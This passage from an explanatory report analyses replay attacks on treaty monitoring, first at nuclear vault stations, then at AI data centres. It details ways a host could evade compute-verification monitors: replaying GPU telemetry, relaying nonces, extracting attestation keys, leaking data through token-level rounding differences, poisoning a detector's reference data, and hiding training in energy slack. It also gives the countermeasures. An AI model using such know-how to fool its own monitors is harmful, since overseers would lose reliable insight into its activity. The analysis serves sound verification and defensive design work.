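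A second stage gives better evidence by calculating how much each signal contributes to the error. It correctly marked 95 to 99 per cent of each false signal's duration, but it could not identify the false signals during the first ten seconds, before the true and false readings had moved far apart.

Two features of the experiment made detection easier than it would be at a treaty station. Vasili and colleagues always left three of the nine signals genuine, the indicators that show whether each control rod is moving. They also knew what a shutdown should look like, and the second stage used that pattern for comparison. A treaty host would try to replay all nine signals and would choose a period in which nothing was supposed to happen.

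*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested replay on simulated water-supply data. Replaying all the signals reduced a learned detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flagged, from 0.60 to 0, while replaying only some of them mostly raised recall. This suggests that the remaining true signals matter a lot for detection.

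A companion study at PUR-1 shows the same dependence in more detail. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, staged the opposite deception, in which a reactor at high power appeared to have shut down. Besides a neural network, they used simple rules that compare signals linked by physics. For instance, the neutron count should change at the rate shown by the separate rate signal. Of the time steps flagged by the network, these shares broke each rule:

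| False signals | Count disagrees with its rate of change | Rate changes without rod movement | Rod positions disagree with movement indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Count and rate of change | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Count, rate of change and rod positions | 0% | 24.5% | 94% |

Once the attacker falsified both the count and its rate of change, the rule that compared them became useless, but the movement indicators still contradicted the false readings. If the attacker had also falsified the indicators to match, these rules would have compared only false readings.

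Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that a detector will miss false data that closely match the expected values, but add that such an attack succeeds only if it causes harm. That is reasonable for a reactor operator worried about making a wrong decision, but at a treaty station, readings that match expectations would conceal a removal.

The Purdue group has since built its detectors into a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the reactor and updates every second. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a chi-squared test much like the one for watermarks. The twin can combine the test's alarms into an anomaly rate over time, which helps to separate brief disturbances, such as an ordinary change of power, from lasting ones. Over full operating cycles, the twin's estimates of reactor power differed from the measurements by 9.2 per cent on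 average. The estimates are useful for operators but too imprecise to expose a forgery with smaller errors.

### The burden of false alarms

At the threshold of 0.15, the detector wrongly flagged 3 per cent of normal time steps. It makes a decision every second, so at a station that runs all day it would raise

0.03 × 86,400 = 2,592

false alarms a day. They would not all be separate incidents. Each decision uses the last ten seconds of data, so one odd reading can affect ten decisions in a row. If the flags came in groups of ten, there would be about 259 incidents a day.

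Combining the flags in each ten-minute block would leave about 120 reports. But those blocks would cover more than four fifths of the day, so an inspector would still have almost as much data to examine.

Requiring the anomaly to persist works better. Suppose the station divides the day into 8,640 separate ten-second windows and raises an alarm only after several flagged windows in a row. The result depends heavily on whether false flags are independent:

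| Flagged windows required | Delay | False alarms a day if flags are independent | False alarms a day if each flag has an even chance of continuing into the next window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 251 | 130 |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 7.5 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 0.23 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 0.007 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 seconds | Practically none | 0.25 |

If flags were independent, a delay of 40 seconds would leave less than one false alarm in 90 days. But real disturbances, such as a room warming up or a pump starting, often last longer than ten seconds. When Erba and colleagues ran a detector for seven quiet hours on a real water-supply testbed, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, and even the longest delay in the table would not have removed either of them.

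Waiting also gives the host time. A rule that required ten flagged windows would take as long as the whole Purdue replay. A persistence rule could also discard the only alarm from a detector that checks readings against a model. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* shows that such a detector may respond only briefly, just after a replay begins.

The inspectorate can raise an alarm immediately if an error is very large, and raise one for a smaller error only if it persists. Dahm and colleagues did something similar by averaging the errors over 5 seconds and over 60 seconds, with a lower threshold for the longer average. Their detector flagged 81 per cent of attack time steps and 0.8 per cent of normal ones. The false flags would still number about 700 a day, although many would belong to the same incident.

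The sensible starting point is the number of alarms that staff can investigate. The IAEA had about 160 unattended systems in 2016. If each produced one false alarm every 90 days, staff would have about 650 to investigate each year, or nearly two a day. If one host attempted a replay each year and the detector caught it, only about one alarm in 650 would be real. Staff who had investigated hundreds of false alarms caused by faulty cables and warm rooms might easily dismiss the real one.

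To meet this limit without a persistence rule, a detector using ten-second windows could wrongly flag only about one window in 780,000, a far lower rate than any in the Purdue results.

### Testing a station with staged replays

Before relying on a station, the inspectorate should try to deceive it. The test should cover the complete station, including its nonces and independent sensors, because data analysis alone cannot catch every replay:

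| Staged test | What should detect it |
|---|---|
| A short loop | The search for loops, within a few cycles |
| A night from the station's archive | The search for repeats, which should also identify the original date |
| A night that is not in the archive | A physical challenge or an independent sensor |
| Synthetic data with realistic noise | A physical challenge or an independent sensor |
| One false signal among several true ones | The comparison between signals |
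| All signals replayed from the same period | A physical challenge, or an independent sensor outside the replay |
| A delayed or interrupted feed | The nonce exchange and the outage alarm |

Each test should include a real event for the replayed data to conceal. For example, testers can move a dummy canister past the hatch while replaying data from a quiet night, then check whether the camera or scale reveals the movement. Without a real event, they learn only whether the software can recognise old data.

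Different people should stage the replays and set the detector's thresholds, and nobody should change the thresholds once testing starts. Vasili and colleagues note that in real use an operator would have to choose the threshold from normal data alone. Their results for normal and replayed data are useful for comparing thresholds, but an acceptance test needs new replays that were not used to choose the threshold.

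Establishing a high detection rate takes many trials. If the station catches all of 30 staged replays, its true rate could still be as low as about 90 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of replays, it would need 59 trials without a miss. The trials have to differ in timing, length and source, because running the same replay 59 times would test little more than running it once.

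False alarms take even longer to measure. If the IAEA's usual 90-day trial produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as one every 30 days. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 90 days, a station would have to run for 270 days without a false alarm. Three identical stations could do this in 90 days if they ran under conditions like those at the real site.

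The quiet period should include ordinary disturbances. Dahm and colleagues tested their detector on nine rapid power changes and 11 genuine shutdowns, since these might cause false alarms. The equivalents at a vault would be a power dip, a guard's round, a declared delivery and a failed lamp. Theos and colleagues warn that a model trained on past data becomes less reliable when plant conditions differ from those in the data, so the inspectorate should repeat part of the test after maintenance and at regular intervals.

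The host may also learn from staged replays which forgeries the station misses, so the inspectorate should run the most revealing tests on an identical unit at its own laboratory. The installed station should not have a connection for feeding in false test data, because it would be as useful to a host as to testers.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

Because staff may not see an alarm for several days, the station and its software have to take the first two steps automatically:

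1. The station preserves the data. It locks the raw readings from at least the previous day so that newer ones cannot overwrite them, and sends its latest hash to the inspectorate. The inspectorate also keeps the version and settings of the detector, because it may later have to explain the alarm to the host or to other states.
2. The inspectorate's software sends a new nonce and, where the station allows it, a physical challenge. It repeats both at random times over the following hours.
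3. Staff ask the host what happened. They should begin with an open question about the whole night and not reveal which sensor raised the alarm or when. An honest host can still answer. A dishonest one has to invent an account without knowing what evidence it must fit.
4. If the answer does not explain the alarm, inspectors visit. They examine the seals and cables, compare the station's memory with the records it sent, test the counter with a known source, and then count and measure the canisters.

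A correct reply to the challenge shows that the sensor is responding now, but the investigation should continue because the host may have stopped the replay a minute earlier. A wrong reply does not prove cheating, since a broken shutter would also cause one.

The count of canisters matters most, because the agreement is about the canisters. If every canister is present with its seal intact and its contents match the earlier measurements, the inspectorate can treat the alarm as a problem with its equipment. Without a visit, it may never be able to tell whether the equipment caused the alarm.

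The agreement therefore needs deadlines for the host's answer and for access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and verify the material. Iran replied the same day, repeating its position that the attacks on its sites and the continuing threats made normal inspections impracticable. By June, inspectors still had not visited, and the satellite images could not show whether the traffic was innocent.

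### When the host cuts the feed

A host that fears a replay detector can stop the data instead and report a fault. The inspectorate should therefore investigate every outage. High availability gives little protection, because a station that works 99.9 per cent of the time can still send no data for 130 minutes in 90 days, enough for six removals of 20 minutes each.

The timing of outages is more informative than their total length. Suppose that the vault's crane runs 2 per cent of the time and that the station has five brief outages in a year. If the two are unrelated, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one outage will coincide with crane use, and only a 0.4 per cent chance that two or more will. To make this comparison, the inspectorate needs a record of the crane's power use from a separate device that keeps working when the station fails.

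A battery and local storage rule out many excuses for missing data. If only the data link fails, the station can keep recording and send everything later with its counter and hash chain intact. If the station itself stops, the inspectorate must leave the gap visible. The Purdue twin keeps estimating the reactor's state when data packets go missing, which helps an operator keep control. At a treaty station, such estimates would fill the gap with the normal behaviour that a dishonest host wants the inspectorate to see.

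An inspectorate can lose a great deal through missing data alone, as the IAEA did in Iran. The agency had installed cameras, seals and other monitoring equipment there under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal altogether in February 2021, and in June 2022 it decided to remove all of this equipment. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) lists disabling cameras among the ways Iran obstructed inspections.

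Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken account of where material and equipment are. Al-Monitor (2026) describes its loss as losing track of the material. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), when the equipment was removed, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency does not expect to restore it.

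A second and larger gap began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The United States later joined. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Before the attacks, the agency had carried out hundreds of inspections a year in Iran, with more than 1,000 person-days of work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. This time, it also lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material.

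The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile, for the day the attacks began, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9. In June 2026, the agency reported that it could not give the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

The gap remained in November 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 war, most recently in September. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally check such highly enriched material every month. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of military attack, while the agency proposed "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

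The agency has even less information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day, so the agency has no earlier inspection to compare with a new one. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

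These gaps did not require any false data, and the host did not cause all of them. The IAEA knows when they began and which conclusions it can no longer draw, whereas a successful replay would have left it wrongly confident in a record that looked complete.

The two losses also differ in how much the inspectorate could recover. Inspectors who regain access can weigh and measure the uranium they find and compare the total with the last estimate. For centrifuges, they would need to know how many Iran had built while nobody was watching, and they could not learn this by counting the machines Iran chose to show them. The vault is closer to the uranium case, because every canister has an identity and a measured content. Any gap long enough for someone to remove a canister should lead to a recount, whatever caused the gap.

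## Replay against the monitoring of AI data centres

Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and a big data centre may hold 100,000 of them. An agreement on AI might let a host use these chips for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) but limit training (creating or changing a model). In a replay attack, the host would record network traffic or power readings during permitted inference, then feed the recording to the monitoring system while the chips trained an undeclared model.

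As of late 2026, no international agreement requires this kind of monitoring. The methods are still proposals, prototypes and laboratory experiments, apart from some commercial security features that chip makers built for other purposes.

An inspectorate can rerun a data centre's past computation and check whether it gets the same answer. This is one advantage over monitoring a plutonium vault, where it cannot repeat a past neutron count.

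### What the proposals would monitor

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, lists rules that rival states might adopt. The states might have to report new models during and after training, deploy only approved ones, and keep AI out of banned uses.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build on a 2025 RAND Corporation proposal for six layers of verification. It separates four questions: whether the declared work really ran, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the chips did anything else, and whether the host has more chips elsewhere. Replay could deceive inspectors about the first three. They cannot answer the fourth by monitoring inside a known data centre.

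| Device | What it would record | What a replay would present | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the GPU | Power, temperature, clock speed | Values from a permitted workload | Tested on real GPUs, but the host's software reads the counters |
| Signed reports from the chip | Which software it loaded | An old report | On the market, but researchers have extracted signing keys |
| Network taps | Hashes of all data entering and leaving | Traffic from a permitted workload | A design and a slow software simulation |
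| Current probes | Electricity drawn by a GPU | A recorded pattern of current | Experiments on single GPUs |
| Cameras and guards | Who enters and what they touch | Old footage | Ordinary technology that the proposals take for granted |

### Reports from the chips themselves

The counters are the cheapest source because every modern data-centre GPU already has them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that uses them to recognise training. The paper's data cover 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the program's accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent across 20 kinds of disguise, but fell to 42.6 per cent on the hardest.

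They consider replay the bigger weakness. The host controls the software that reads the counters, so it could replay values recorded from an authorised workload while a hidden one runs. Better workload recognition would not help, because the program would be analysing genuine readings of permitted work.

Signed reports, known as attestations, are harder to replay. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains how they work on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The GPU signs measurements of its own state together with the inspectorate's nonce, so the inspectorate can detect an old report. The GPU creates the signing key at start-up and certifies it with a permanent key inside the chip. The inspectorate then compares the measurements with those of an approved configuration.

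In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* named scale as the main limitation, because the protected mode did not yet support several GPUs working together. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. This partly addresses the limitation, but the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs.

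Key theft is a more serious problem. SecurityWeek reported on an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign the processor's reports. An attacker with these keys can run AI workloads without the protections that the reports are meant to confirm. The nonce does not protect against a stolen key. The attack requires physical access, which rules out most intruders but not a host.

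A host without a stolen key could relay the nonce to an approved GPU elsewhere. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving a GPU heavy calculations at unpredictable times and checking the answer and the delay, since a weaker processor or a remote site would respond too slowly. Timing memory reads would be a stricter test. Cankaya puts a read from a server's own memory at about 100 nanoseconds and a read from another server's memory at one to two microseconds. A timer beside the server could in principle distinguish the two, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this.

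### Committing to everything that crosses the boundary

Network taps avoid the need to trust the GPUs. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Combined with the evaluation method in Cankaya's working paper, the process would run as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where the host could hide a message, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random values, it combines numbers that the host and the inspectorate each committed to in advance.
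2. The tap hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the inspectorate. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of this signal, so it can check that nothing else is leaving. Each side records when the hash arrives.
3. The host stores the original data, with an index showing which requests and answers belong to each hash.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks hashes at random. The host has to enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site, which hash the data again and compare the results.
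5. These computers repeat the declared work and compare their output with the recorded answer. The inspectorate learns whether the checks passed, and which hashes are suspect if they did not.

The hashes do the same job as the daily deposits from an offline station, but they arrive continuously.

For the last two steps, Cankaya suggests at least three independent computer systems, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree. Each party can use ordinary GPUs for the heavy computation, even if it doesn't trust them, by not giving them the answer that the host recorded. A compromised GPU then cannot simply return that answer.

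If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate.

### Which replays the taps expose

| What the host does | What the inspectorate would find |
|---|---|
| Replaces a stored record with an older one | The hash does not match |
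| Sends invented answers while the chips train | Recomputation gives different answers |
| Fetches answers from another data centre | The answers also appear in the incoming traffic, unless the host has hidden them there |
| Sends stored answers to repeated questions | Both checks pass |
| Uses a cable without a tap | Nothing |

The fourth case is the closest to a classic replay. Suppose the host's own staff, posing as customers, send last week's questions again, and the cluster returns last week's answers from a disk. Recomputation would confirm every answer, because the declared model originally produced it, but most of the chips would be free for other work.

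Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the cluster had no time or spare capacity for hidden work. That follows only if the cluster computed the answers when it sent them. A search for repeated hashes would not show whether it did, because a common message format includes a time and an identifier in every piece of an answer, and these change the hash.

Cankaya's working paper contains a possible remedy. The inspectorate could supply fresh random values while the model is running, and the host would have to combine them with the model's intermediate results and commit to the outcome. To do this with stored text, the host would also need to have kept the intermediate results, which are far too large to store for all its traffic. This addition is essential against replay, although the paper presents it as optional.

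The taps also do not record traffic between GPUs inside the cluster. Their main purpose is to stop the host from getting the results of hidden work out. Taps on the internal links could observe training more directly, but those links carry much more data. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether optical splitters can work at those data rates.

### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the inspectorate checks n at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

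1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The total number of records makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of false records | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically certain | About 30 |
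| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling works well for detecting hidden training because training takes so long. A US order once required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An NVIDIA A100, an older GPU, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format, so 100,000 of them would need about 37 days to reach that threshold. If the host could divert only 1 per cent of their capacity, the same training would take ten years. To finish much sooner, the host would have to falsify a much larger share of the records, which 300 checks would almost certainly reveal.

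Short events take many more random checks to catch. A 20-minute deception is only 0.015 per cent of a 90-day record, so the inspectorate would need about 19,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Sending out a finished one-terabyte model would take just 25 seconds at the 40 gigabytes a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a large cluster. For the same chance of catching that in 90 days of steady traffic, the inspectorate would need more than 900,000 checks. It should therefore also target large file transfers, using labels that the host has to attach to its hashes. A host could still escape a small sample by labelling the model as ordinary answers.

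The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record and always passes an honest one. If a software fault caused one in 1,000 recomputations of honest records to fail, 300 checks a day would produce about 27 false alarms in 90 days.

### Whether the computation is reproducible

The most common objection to recomputation is that GPUs don't always give exactly the same result twice. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together.

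*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of this variation is predictable. Under the same conditions, repeated runs with standard software gave results that were identical to the last bit. The exceptions came from code for certain compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. A host can use other code instead.

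To make inference reproducible, the host has to record the GPU type, the exact model, how it divided the work between GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Usually only the batch size changes during operation.

The inspectorate does not need the same GPUs to check samples. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models. In a test on one part of a small language model, none of 71 million intermediate values differed from the GPU's. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of server processors could check enough samples for a data centre of any size.

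This is a strong answer for inference, although the program does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use. It is less certain to work for training, which often involves additions in an unpredictable order, and Cankaya tested only inference. Leading developers already favour reproducible alternatives, however. An agreement that allowed only inference at a site could work without recomputing training, but one that allowed some training could not yet rely on this method.

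### Hidden channels in permitted traffic

If recomputation tolerates small differences, the host can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Their main countermeasure is exact recomputation, which leaves no differences to hide data in.

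The host could also send signals by interrupting answers at chosen points and blaming hardware faults. At a normal fault rate, this would carry about a kilobit a day. That is too little to send a model, but a single bit would be enough to signal whether a hidden experiment had worked. The design does not limit hidden messages in the incoming traffic, so ordinary-looking requests could carry instructions to the cluster.

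The host, in turn, worries that the inspectorate could work out the contents of messages from their hashes. If each hash covered a single token and the rest of the message were predictable, the inspectorate could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could test the likely combinations of about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

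### Costs and physical coverage

The host must store everything that the taps hash. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues calculate up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard disks. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The cost estimate leaves out spare copies, electricity and staff, but it assumes an extremely wasteful data format, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

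Nobody has yet built the complete gateway or shown that it can keep up with data-centre traffic. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, some 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packets at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits, using about 13 per cent of a commercial programmable chip, could process 410 gigabits a second.

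Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They let a host prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. At that rate, 100 GPUs in a cluster of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the inspectorate could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not yet reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

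All of this depends on the taps covering every route out of the cluster. The host could send data out through a cable that was left untapped, or by radio, sound or signals on the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. The proposal requires continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, as well as sensors for radio and sound.

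The taps also have to report the traffic accurately. The host can protect its secrets by checking the hashes against its own copy of the traffic. The inspectorate gets its assurance by building and guarding its own tap and inspecting the fibre splitters, which are simple enough to examine under a microscope. Cankaya leaves open how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. The inspectorate has to treat missing hashes like any other outage.

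### Power readings as an independent check

A current probe can show whether a GPU is doing something other than its declared work, even if the network traffic looks normal. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on AI models that were new to it.

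They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99 per cent of recordings. For the fourth, which mixes small updates to a model with inference, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. In a test recording, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

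The host's best opportunity to hide training may come before monitoring begins, while the inspectorate records the declared work as a reference. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 reference samples that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all the training in the best-disguised test run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. It still detected more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors need to supervise the reference recording and test the detector with well-disguised training.

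In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the detector raised one false alarm, which occurred while the GPU was idle. One event gives only a rough rate, but at that rate 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson tested one small model on one GPU, and has not shown that a single probe could monitor several GPUs together.

Kimpson also assumed that the host could not touch the probe. At a treaty site, the inspectorate would have to protect the probe and its cable as it would those of a radiation detector. The probe did not measure the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

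Even a perfect power meter cannot show how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy per operation on an A100 varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. A host could therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work. They constructed a schedule that hid operations equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. At that rate, 100,000 A100s could complete 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 90 days.

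If the inspectorate could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, it would know how much energy that work should take. Under the strictest assumptions, this would reduce the upper limit on hidden work to 5.9 per cent of capacity. The same 10²⁶ operations would then take at least 20 months.
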